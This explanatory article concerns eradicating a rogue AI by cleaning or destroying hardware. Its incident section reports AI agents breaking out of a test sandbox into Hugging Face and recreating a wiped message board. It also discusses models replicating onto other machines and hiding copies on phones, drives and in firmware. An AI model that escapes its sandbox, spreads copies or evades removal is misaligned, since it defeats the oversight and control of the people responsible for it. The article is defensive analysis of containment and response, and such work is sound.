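# Destroying Computing Hardware to Eliminate a Rogue AI

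## What it would mean to destroy an AI's hardware

Destroying computing hardware is a last resort that some researchers have proposed against a rogue AI, an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Operators can normally stop an AI by shutting down the machines it runs on. If the system had escaped and copied itself widely, they would no longer know which machines those were, and they would have to deal with every device that held a copy to end the threat permanently. As of December 2026, nobody has tried to destroy a rogue AI this way. The idea is discussed in a small literature on AI emergencies, most of it less than two years old. The limited practical evidence comes from related work, such as destroying data and removing persistent malicious software.

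### The model as a stored file

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a set of files. Nearly all of the data in them is weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The weights and a small amount of code are enough for a computer to run the model. The computer copies the weights from storage, such as a disk, into its much faster working memory, and a processor then does the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but storage can keep the weights for years.

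If a model runs on a single server and a technician unplugs that server, the computation stops and the working memory empties, but the drive still holds the weights. When somebody plugs the server back in, the operating system starts and launches whatever programs its settings list. If the model's program is among them, it loads the weights from the drive and the same model runs again, having lost only the calculation that was under way. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) described this restart from disk in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* and concluded that the target has to be an AI's memory, rather than its power supply or processor.

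Somebody therefore has to clean or destroy the drive. Sanitisation means treating a device so that nobody can recover its data. Cleaning is sanitisation that leaves the device usable, while destruction is physical damage that leaves the device unusable and its data unrecoverable. For the single server, either would eliminate the AI, provided that no other copy exists.

That condition is hard to meet, partly because computers are in so many places. An embedded processor is a chip built into a larger product, such as a car, a drone, a disk drive or an electricity meter, to do a fixed job. Even an ordinary desktop computer stores software outside its main drive. Its components contain firmware, which is software stored in the component itself, and firmware usually survives when someone reinstalls the operating system. Many of these parts are far too small to hold a large model, but the people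 running a removal operation still have to judge which ones are safe to leave alone.

### Containment and eradication

Computer security staff have long distinguished stopping an intruder from removing one. The widely used incident-handling guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology places containment, eradication and recovery after the detection of an attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the same sequence to AI. Containment here means stopping a rogue AI from acting or spreading, without necessarily removing it. Eradication, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, means removing every copy from which the AI could restart.

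He considers only catastrophes. He takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which describes one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Containment, in his scheme, targets what a running system depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. It can succeed even if the AI survives, so long as the AI can no longer operate freely. Unplugging the single server was containment in this sense.

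Containment must end eventually. Gruetzemacher expects the most severe shutdowns to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so the pressure to restore services would be intense. But if the AI's files are still in place when the power and networks return, the danger will be nearly as great as before. He therefore argues that the AI should be eradicated before anyone lifts the restrictions.

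How hard it would be to eliminate a rogue AI depends on the kind of incident. If people lose control by accident, for example because many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise them, it may be enough to disable whatever lets the agents coordinate. An AI that actively resists removal could be harder to eliminate. Gruetzemacher suggests that it might leave copies that are stored but not running on ordinary consumer devices, or deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. Such copies are hypothetical. His evidence for deception and resistance to shutdown comes from experiments on existing models, not from real emergencies.

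Gruetzemacher sees only one sure solution, leaving some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. If people wanted their networks and computers back, replacing the equipment outright would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. He doubts any society would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

### Where the proposal comes from

Wittkotter, of a company called ASI Safety Lab, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, base their case for destroying hardware on a worst-case assumption. They assume that an artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people in most skills, could be inside everything digital, including storage devices, processors, network cards, cameras, and even old thumb drives and CDs. They conclude that humans must "clean or destroy" every potentially infected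 device. The size of that job depends on how many devices are under suspicion, which could be a very large number even if there were only a handful of copies, as long as nobody knew where they were.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy call mass destruction a last resort because people need their devices. They would prefer every device to have a hardware component that responds to an emergency signal by locking the AI out. The owner would then get full use of the device back, the AI's data would become inaccessible or disappear, and further protections would keep the AI from returning. Much of their argument depends on these protections. A familiar objection to any off-switch is that an AI could move its code to another machine. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that, with preparation, every hiding place will eventually be destroyed or unusable. But if cleaned devices can pick up the AI again from devices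 that haven't been cleaned yet, the operation may never finish.

Their scheme also requires every country to make the component mandatory in new devices. They acknowledge that older equipment is the weak point, since only some of it could be retrofitted. They want laws that would allow any device without the component to be destroyed in an existential emergency, and they want people to identify in advance which devices would be beyond recovery. The scheme is still a design proposal, so an operation in the next few years would have to deal almost entirely with equipment that nobody had prepared.

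Planning a response to a rogue AI became a subject of its own in 2025, with much of the work done at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, that simulated a meeting of senior US national security officials about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined more drastic measures: electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. The general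 press had taken up the question by January 2026, when Vox observed that killing a rogue AI might require killing the internet, or large parts of it.

Most of this work is about preparing for an incident and stopping it. Gruetzemacher treats removal as a separate stage but leaves detection and verification largely outside his framework. A removal operation would need guidance there, because his restrictions are supposed to stay in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

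### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged such cases, according to Tom's Guide's October overview, *AI agents are going rogue*. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's agents, however, worked around their restrictions. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them.

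Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of the July incident, mentions destroying hardware in its account of the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists closing the flaws that let the agents in, removing their foothold, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes quarantining the weights of the model chiefly responsible, pausing some training and strengthening the isolation of its research systems. The companies had no evident reason to destroy hardware, since neither reports finding a copy of the model's weights on an outside machine. Hugging Face had to remove an intruder's access and code from its servers, which is a smaller job than removing an AI.

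An episode from early July shows the problem of reinfection on a very small scale. Agents at OpenAI had turned an internal software service into an improvised message board. After an outage, the security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, although the people leading the response did not know it existed. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a way to set up another one. The parallel with removing a rogue AI is loose because a message board came back, not a model, but the team had still cleaned one system while the source of the trouble remained active.

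Experts disagree about what the incidents mean for the future. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September that within six to 12 months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He meant a more capable version of the July swarm (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described a more concrete scenario in which an AI system might arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware, where its developer could not switch it off and whoever was paying might not know it was there. Companies are building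 kill switches, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Other researchers see the episode as poor security practice. A sandbox is meant to be a closed environment for testing software, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University pointed out to CNN that OpenAI's was not completely closed (Hadas Gold, *What went wrong*, 2026). Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the sandboxes were "extremely lax" and that the agents had done what their training rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that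 such a test belongs on machines with no internet connection.

These criticisms are persuasive about how the agents got out, but they bear less on what a more capable model could do once it was out, which is what worries Amodei and Aguirre. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has the stronger objection on that point. He told Gulf News that the most capable models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He would take the fear of a takeover more seriously if there were evidence that models can replicate themselves on other systems.

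Some evidence of that kind already existed. In tests published in May 2026, language models broke into remote computers, copied model weights onto them and started working replicas. These tests do not show that the largest models could spread in the same way. But capable models do run outside the leading laboratories. Hugging Face analysed the July attack by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. Thickstun's argument is also about running a model, not storing one, and a drive can store a model that no nearby processor could run.

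### Four tasks

If a rogue AI left copies on an unknown number of machines, removing it completely would require people to decide which devices matter, find them, clean or destroy them, and check the result. All four tasks are trivial when the AI is on a single server, since everyone knows which machine it is and where to find it.

An operation to destroy a rogue AI's hardware has to identify which devices could store a usable copy of the AI and which could run one. If it includes too few devices, it will miss copies, and if it includes too many, it may wipe or destroy equipment that hospitals and power stations depend on. Finding the devices requires an inventory, but much of the world's hardware is in private hands, in storage or under governments that may not cooperate. Wiping or destroying the devices is the most familiar step, because organisations already do both to dispose of sensitive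 data, though not on every kind of device at once.

Checking involves examining each treated device for a surviving copy and establishing that the inventory of devices is complete. An inventory can be correct about every device it lists and still omit others, and inspecting the listed devices, however carefully, will not reveal the missing ones.

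## Which devices an AI could be stored or run on

A device could help a rogue AI survive by running the model, storing all or part of the model's files, or holding a small program that helps restart the AI later. A server in a data centre can do all three. A USB stick can store a model but can't run one, and the chip in a thermostat has room for little more than a short program.

The list of devices to remove depends on which of these roles the people in charge worry about. If they care only about devices that can run a very large model at a useful speed, the list is mainly servers in data centres. If stored copies count, they have to add laptops, external drives, backup tapes and, for smaller models, phones and memory cards. If restart programs count too, the list includes almost anything with a chip that runs software.

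### The case for targeting memory

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think an AI needs power, memory, a processor and communication, but they would target memory because they argue that only memory defines the AI. They would leave power, processors and networks available as bait, since an AI that used them might reveal where its files were.

The premise about power is sound, as the example of the unplugged server showed. The premise about networks is also right about survival, because a model that fits on one machine can run there without a connection. But an unconnected model can't copy itself to other machines, and it can act only through whatever its own machine controls. Gruetzemacher counts networks among the infrastructure an advanced AI would need to function worldwide, although he thinks some kinds of infrastructure would be enough on their own for it to survive locally. The two accounts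 are compatible, since his list concerns containment and their argument concerns eradication.

To eliminate the AI, people would have to remove every copy of its weights, including those on devices it never accessed, such as its developer's backups. They would also have to remove inexact copies, because engineers routinely compress models by storing each weight less precisely, and the compressed version usually behaves much like the original. An AI agent also relies on other files, such as its instructions and its notes on the task. Deleting these but leaving the weights would remove the agent's plans, but the same model could start again with new plans.

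The remaining component is the processor, which can replace another only if it can run the model. Whether an ordinary device can do that depends mostly on the model's size.

### Fitting a model onto a device

Developers describe the size of a model by its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The storage a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits each one takes up. Sixteen bits is a common full-precision format, and four bits is a common compressed one. At four bits each, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. A microcontroller, the simplest kind of embedded processor, might have 1 MB of storage, so the model would be about 500,000 times too big for it.

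The largest models that anyone can download are now bigger than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, its files take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at four bits, too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards. It would take 18 of Nvidia's H100 processors for AI servers, each with 80 GB of memory, just to hold the four-bit version.

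Speed also limits which devices could run an AI. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. Many large models have a design called a mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into groups (the experts) and uses only a few groups for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 208 billion operations. A chip that managed 100 million operations a second would need about 35 minutes per token, and more than a week for a reply of 300 words. These times assume that the chip could read the model's weights, but it has nowhere to store them.

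On larger computers, moving the weights often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. The processor has to read the active weights for every token, and a drive is much slower to read from than working memory. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) measured this with a model of 235 billion parameters whose compressed files take up 134 GB. The test computer read the experts, the parts of the model used only for some tokens, from its solid-state drive as it needed them. Each token needed about 12 GB of weights, the drive could deliver 2.4 GB a second, and the computer produced 0.44 tokens a second. A usable speed of ten tokens a second would have required 120 GB a second, 50 times what the drive could deliver.

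A large model can run on modest equipment, though slowly. Haorui Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 748.5 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Li compressed the model to about 362 GB to fit on the laptop's 1 TB drive, and kept in memory only the roughly 8 GB of weights that the model uses constantly. The model has 384 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses six per layer for each token, so the laptop read from the drive only the experts it needed that were not already in memory. It generated English, Chinese and computer code at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. A 69-token answer in English took about six and a half minutes. With a 3,764-token prompt, the laptop took more than five minutes to begin its answer. Li did not establish how much ability the model lost in compression.

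The laptop example supports Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's premise about processors, at least for models of that size. Very few machines could host the most capable models at full speed, as John Thickstun argued after the July incident, but many more could run a large model slowly. At Li's speeds, a laptop running nonstop would generate between 18,000 and 62,000 tokens a day. An AI agent can easily use more than that on one demanding task. A copy running this slowly would be a weak attacker, though if the laptop were online, the copy might be able to move to a faster machine.

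A smaller model with four billion parameters at four bits each takes up only 2 GB. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which is about that size, needs roughly 2.5 GB and runs on phones with 8 GB of working memory, as The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. The average smartphone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB, according to Counterpoint research figures in MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026), and 12 GB is becoming standard in expensive phones. Older phones still in use will often have less. The small Gemma 4 models also run on the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and on the Jetson Nano, a board that engineers build into robots and other machines, as Kundu reports in *Google's Gemma 4 AI can run on smartphones, no Internet required*.

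Heavier compression lets phones run larger models. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes how the company PrismML shrank a model of 27 billion parameters from 54 GB to 3.9 GB by cutting each weight from 16 bits to little more than one. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory allows a single app only about 6 GB, so the usual four-bit version, at 18 GB, would not fit. In PrismML's own tests, the phone version kept about 90% of the original's performance. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* notes that the larger losses were in understanding images, following instructions and using tools. An agent depends heavily on the last two. *EStream* (2026) describes tests of mixture-of-experts models, including one with 30 billion parameters, on a phone with about 16 GB of memory.

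A phone can store a much larger model than it can comfortably run. The market researcher TrendForce expects 256 GB of storage to become standard for mainstream Android phones by the end of 2026, according to Android Authority's *The average smartphone will get more storage in 2026, despite price hikes*. An empty phone with that much storage would have room for the 134 GB model that ran poorly from a desktop drive. A list of devices that could hold a copy would therefore have to include phones, even if the escaped model were far too big to run on one.

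| Model | Parameters | Storage needed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 4 billion active | 2.5 GB | phone with 8 GB of memory |
| Bonsai 27B, smallest version | 27 billion | 3.9 GB | iPhone with 12 GB of memory |
| Qwen3-235B, compressed | 235 billion | 134 GB | one computer reading from its drive, at 0.44 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compressed | 748.5 billion | 362 GB | laptop with 24 GB of memory, at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second |
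| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at four bits | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | at least 18 server processors with 80 GB each, to hold it all in fast memory |

### How quickly the requirement is falling

Any cut-off based on these figures would go out of date. Researchers at Tsinghua University compared 51 open models and found that, between February 2023 and April 2025, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months, a trend they call the Densing Law (Tsinghua University, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*). If the trend continued, a model with about four billion parameters, small enough to fit on a phone, would match a trillion-parameter model after eight halvings, or about 28 months.

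The extrapolation appears not to hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) separates skills such as reasoning, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, from facts, which a model has to store. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, and compared the answers of 100 open models with known release dates. If facts followed the Densing Law, newer models would know clearly more than older ones of the same size, but Li found no measurable improvement over time. A model small enough to run on a phone may therefore come to reason as well as a much larger, older model while knowing far fewer facts. This would probably handicap a rogue AI less if it were online, since it could look up many of the facts it lacked.

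Other measures also show a fast decline. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available six to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from economic forces and more efficient hardware, so it overstates how fast the models themselves are shrinking.

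The best small models of 2026 are consistent with the trend. In September the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, a score of 15 on its index of general ability. That was four points above the next best model with under four billion parameters and one point below a model about three times its size. Among models with four to 40 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B highest. The programmer Simon Willison called Qwen3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison (2026)). Even at four bits per parameter, a model the size of Qwen3.8 27B is too big for a phone and for most laptops. PrismML's compression is meant to make such models small enough to fit.

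### Does every chip count?

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume, as a worst case, that the AI could be inside everything digital. If this refers to a capable model, many devices have too little storage to hold it. A microcontroller with 1 MB of storage would need 2,000 times as much to hold even the 2 GB model that fits on a phone. Chips whose firmware survives an ordinary erasure generally have too little storage as well. A CD holds about 700 MB, roughly half of what Google's smallest Gemma 4 model needs. But a modern thumb drive can easily hold a phone-sized model, and some can hold a much larger one.

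Storage capacity is therefore a better guide than whether a device is digital. A cut-off of 1 GB, for example, would exclude the simplest embedded processors but include phones, laptops, servers and most removable drives. The cut-off would need to be lowered as models shrink, but a thousandfold gap leaves some margin.

Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that an AI could divide its weights among many consumer devices and leave behind a small program to restart it. Devices too small to hold a whole model would then matter. But the restart program would be useless without the weights, so the people running the operation would need to include microcontrollers only if they couldn't be sure they had removed every set of weights.

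The cut-off also depends on what has escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a scenario in which modestly capable agents spread across cloud servers and consumer devices and are hard to eradicate because there are so many. Phones would matter as places for these agents to run, but if a single multi-trillion-parameter model had escaped, they would matter mainly as places to store pieces of it. The developer would know the model's size, so investigators could set a sensible cut-off quite early, unless the AI had also produced a smaller version of itself.

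### Copies that people hold

A developer normally keeps several copies of a model's weights, including backups, and may want to preserve one after an incident so that investigators can study it. OpenAI quarantined a model after the July break-in, which took it out of use but did not necessarily delete it. Strict eradication would require the developer to destroy these copies too.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose deliberately keeping some copies in shelters, probably run by governments, where AIs could leave backups from which people could later revive them. They hope this would give an AI in hiding a reason to come forward and accept human law. However, removing an AI from all other devices would then only suspend it, because it could restart from its backup. People would have to rely on the shelter's security for as long as the shelter existed.

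Offline copies are harder to find. A backup tape in a vault or an old drive in a drawer uses no power and no network, so Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's bait would not expose it. The owner may have forgotten it or not know what is on it. Such a copy can do nothing until somebody connects it, so finding it is less urgent than finding a running one, but an operation that stopped before finding it would be incomplete.

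Published weights are the hardest case because a company can take down its own download page, but it can't recall the files or say where they all are. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Google says that people have downloaded its Gemma models more than 400 million times, though that figure covers several generations and presumably many repeat downloads, so it is not a count of devices.

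No plausible campaign of hardware destruction could eliminate such a model. It would have to find everyone who had ever obtained a copy, in every country, including people who keep it offline and see no reason to give up something they hold legally. Anyone who was missed could redistribute it. If a rogue AI were based on a published model, responders could target the machines it was running on, along with its instructions, its accounts and any changes to its weights. That might end the incident, but someone could still use the original model to build another rogue AI.

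Public models are also not far behind private ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, and in October that the gap in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). If those gaps persist, destroying every copy of an escaped private model would eliminate that AI, but anyone could probably download one with similar abilities within a year or so.

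## Cleaning a device and destroying it

People who suspect that a device holds a copy of a rogue AI can either clean the device and return it to its owner or destroy it. Organisations face the same choice when they retire a computer that has held medical records or state secrets, so people fighting a rogue AI can draw on established procedures. But those procedures are designed to stop a stranger from reading a discarded drive, not to stop any computer from loading the model again, and a method that is good enough for one purpose can fail at the other.

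### Clear, purge and destroy

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the usual American reference, distinguishes three levels of sanitisation: clear, purge and destroy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in September 2025 as the second revision of SP 800-88. Each level protects against a different degree of effort to recover the data.

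Clearing a drive means using ordinary write commands to overwrite the data in every location a user can reach. This prevents someone who plugs the drive into a computer from reading the old data in the normal way. Some simple devices offer only a factory reset, which may delete the pointers to the files but leave their contents in place. The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard still counts this as clearing if the device gives its user no easy way to recover the data.

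Purging makes data infeasible to recover, even for a laboratory with the most advanced equipment, but it can leave the drive usable. It often relies on commands built into the drive that reach areas ordinary write commands can't. Destruction makes recovery just as infeasible and also leaves the device unable to store data.

Clearing is the lowest level of sanitisation, but it is more effective against a rogue AI than that ranking suggests. A program reads a drive through the same connection as any other user, so if ordinary commands no longer return the weights, no program on that computer can load them. Someone with a laboratory might still recover them, but the AI would need that person's help. Clearing and most purging do depend on the device carrying out its instructions, which a company retiring its own laptops can usually assume it will. If an intruder has changed the software inside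 the drive, whether the drive can be trusted matters more than the level of sanitisation, because it could report that it had erased everything and keep the data.

### Erasing by software

The oldest method is overwriting, which replaces the data with zeros or other meaningless values. It works well on a magnetic hard disk because the new data normally goes in the same physical place as the old. Some organisations used to overwrite a disk up to 39 times. The NIST draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection, and recommends purging or destroying the drive if one pass isn't enough.

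Flash memory, which is used in phones, USB sticks and solid-state drives, can't replace a small piece of data in place, because it has to erase a whole block of memory at a time. When a computer changes a file, the drive's controller (a small processor inside the drive) writes the new version somewhere else and updates its internal map. The old version stays where it was until the controller erases that block. Drives also have spare memory that makes them faster and longer-lasting, but the computer can't address it directly. The NIST draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold about 30 copies of the 3.9 GB model that PrismML made for the iPhone.

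*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) measured how much data remained on these drives after erasure. The researchers filled the drives with an easily recognised pattern, applied an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly, bypassing the controller. The drives had between 6% and 25% more memory than advertised. In one test, the researchers saved 1,000 small files and found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

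| Method | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drive's own erase command | 7 drives on which they could check the result | 4 erased reliably; 2 worked only under certain conditions; 1 reported success but kept all its data |
| Overwriting the whole drive | 8 drives without encryption | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of its data after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | 13 published methods and commercial programs | Between 4% and 75% of the file remained on solid-state drives, and up to 85% on USB drives |

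The drive that falsely reported success is the most worrying result. A computer could still open its files normally, and a programming error had caused the failure, without any attacker. The two drives that worked only some of the time at least reported their failures correctly. The single-file results rule out deleting only the model's files. Anyone cleaning a solid-state drive should erase all of it, so the owner will lose whatever isn't backed up elsewhere.

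These figures are 15 years old and come from a dozen drives, so they don't give a failure rate for current products. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University in the Netherlands examined solid-state drives that encrypt their contents and found that they could recover all the data on many models without the password. They tested whether the drives kept data private, not whether they erased it, but their results are another reason to doubt manufacturers' claims. NIST shares this concern. In its announcement of the final guidelines, NIST listed among the important changes new advice on establishing trust in how a vendor has built its erase functions.

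Encryption also provides the fastest way to erase a drive. A self-encrypting drive scrambles everything it stores, using a key kept inside the drive. If the drive deletes the key, the scrambled data stays on the chips but nobody can read it. This is called cryptographic erasure, and it takes less than a second. Overwriting can take far longer. When Wei's team wrote to some drives in random order, a single pass took more than 100 hours. The difference would matter greatly in an operation that had to erase millions of devices.

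Cryptographic erasure works only if the drive encrypted the data from the start and someone deletes every copy of the key, including backups. In their worst case, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that a superintelligence could steal any encryption key it wanted, which would break the second condition. An AI that had saved the key elsewhere could decrypt the data if it regained access to the drive. Confirming that the key is gone is also hard, because the chips are full of scrambled data whether or not the key was deleted. Wei and colleagues describe a compromise in which the drive deletes the key and then erases every block, so that someone can take a sample drive apart and check that the blocks were erased.

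Cryptographic erasure may be the only choice for a customer who rents cloud storage, because the customer can't reach the physical drives and the provider may have spread the data over many of them. An operation against a rogue AI in the cloud would therefore need the provider's cooperation to do anything more thorough.

### Magnets, shredders and furnaces

A hard disk stores data in the magnetic direction of tiny regions on a spinning platter. A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to scramble those directions. It also removes the markings that the drive uses to find its place on the platter, so the drive usually stops working. Flash memory stores data as electric charge trapped in insulated cells, and a magnetic field doesn't release the charge. Wei's team thought the field might still ruin flash chips by creating electric currents in their metal layers. They put seven chips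 through a degausser that could thoroughly erase modern hard disks, and all seven kept their data.

Degaussing has become less dependable even for magnetic disks, because newer ones need a stronger field. The US National Security Agency (NSA) rates each degausser for the disks it can handle. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) tells staff to test the machine before every session, since a hard knock or a temperature above about 49°C can permanently weaken a degausser that uses permanent magnets. After degaussing, staff must also bend or otherwise deform the platters. Connolly reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that NIST's draft guidelines still described degaussing as a possible way to destroy a drive, but the final version says it "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". Connolly writes for Blancco, which sells erasure software and so has an interest in alternatives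 to degaussing.

Some drives contain both magnetic platters and flash memory. The NSA warns that laptop hard disks made after 2005, and business hard disks made after 2012, may be hybrids with flash on the circuit board. A degausser would erase the platters but not the flash, so staff have to remove the board and treat it separately. Some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical at first glance, and staff can tell them apart only by checking the model number. A specialist can do this for a few hundred drives, but hurried workers handling millions would make mistakes, and some of those mistakes would leave devices that still hold a usable copy of the AI.

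Shredding works however a drive stores data, as long as the pieces are small enough. As manufacturers pack data more densely, each piece holds more of it. NIST now recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data. Its draft also warns that bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it can leave parts that a laboratory could read. This caution makes sense for state secrets, where one recovered page can do harm. It is probably excessive for a model, because someone would have to recover a large share of the weights and put them in the right order before a computer could load them. Thorough shredding should eliminate a copy, but a single bullet might miss the memory chips.

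Incineration is the surest method. The NSA requires more than 670°C for hard disks, 650°C for magnetic tape and 600°C for CDs. For one recent type of hard disk, which uses a laser to heat the platter while writing, incineration is the only method approved in the manual itself. These disks have been on sale since about 2020, mainly for data centres, where the largest models run.

### Software that survives a reinstallation

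Erasing the main drive leaves the rest of the computer as it was. A desktop's motherboard has a chip that stores the firmware for starting the machine. The drive, network card and graphics card also have firmware. A server usually has a management controller as well, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely even when the server is switched off.

In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called the Equation Group could replace the firmware in hard drives from more than a dozen brands. The altered firmware survived reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and could maintain a hidden storage area on the disk. Most drives had no function for reading their firmware back, so an owner couldn't easily check it. Kaspersky found very few victims of this tool, and concluded that the group reserved it for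 especially valuable targets.

Three years later, the Slovak security company ESET described LoJax, the first malware found attacking PCs' startup firmware in the real world. LoJax reinstalled malicious software in Windows when the computer started, so replacing the hard drive didn't remove it. ESET advised victims to rewrite the firmware chip with a clean copy or, if they couldn't, to replace the motherboard.

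Manufacturers try to prevent such attacks by having the device check that its firmware is genuine. The check begins with a component called the root of trust, which people must assume is sound before they can check anything else about the device. In September 2025 the security company Binarly reported two flaws in how Supermicro server boards checked new firmware for the management controller. Someone who already had administrator access to the controller could install altered firmware that passed the check. One flaw bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier problem, and the other bypassed the controller's root of trust. Researchers found these flaws before any known attack.

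These firmware chips are too small to hold a capable model, but malicious firmware could still help a rogue AI. It could let the AI back into a machine that people believed they had cleaned, if a copy of the weights survived elsewhere. Malicious firmware in a drive could also interfere with erasure, leaving weights on a drive that reports being empty. This second risk is more serious for eradication because a drive can hold a whole model.

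How common firmware infection would be depends on the AI. Firmware differs between manufacturers and often between models, so an attacker has to do separate work for each type of device. The Equation Group, which Kaspersky considered one of the most advanced hacking groups it had seen, used its malicious drive firmware sparingly. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that a superintelligence could modify any software on any device, which would remove that limit. The known cases show that malicious code can hide in firmware, but not that a rogue AI would be in all of it.

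### Three decisions to destroy or replace

Organisations have already had to decide whether to trust a device after an attack. Barracuda Networks, an American security company, sells an appliance that filters email. Attackers had been exploiting a flaw in it since October 2022 and had installed malicious software on some units. Barracuda released patches on 20 and 21 May 2023. On 6 June it told affected customers to replace the hardware immediately, whatever patches they had installed, according to TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately*. Two days later it still hadn't explained how the replacement would work.

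Neither patching nor wiping a compromised appliance was enough to keep attackers out, according to Dark Reading's *Barracuda Warns ESG Appliances Need Urgent Rip & Replace*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeated the instruction to replace affected appliances in *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) and urged customers to search for signs of malicious activity. But customers whose devices showed no compromise only had to install the updates and confirm with Barracuda that the devices were up to date, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023).

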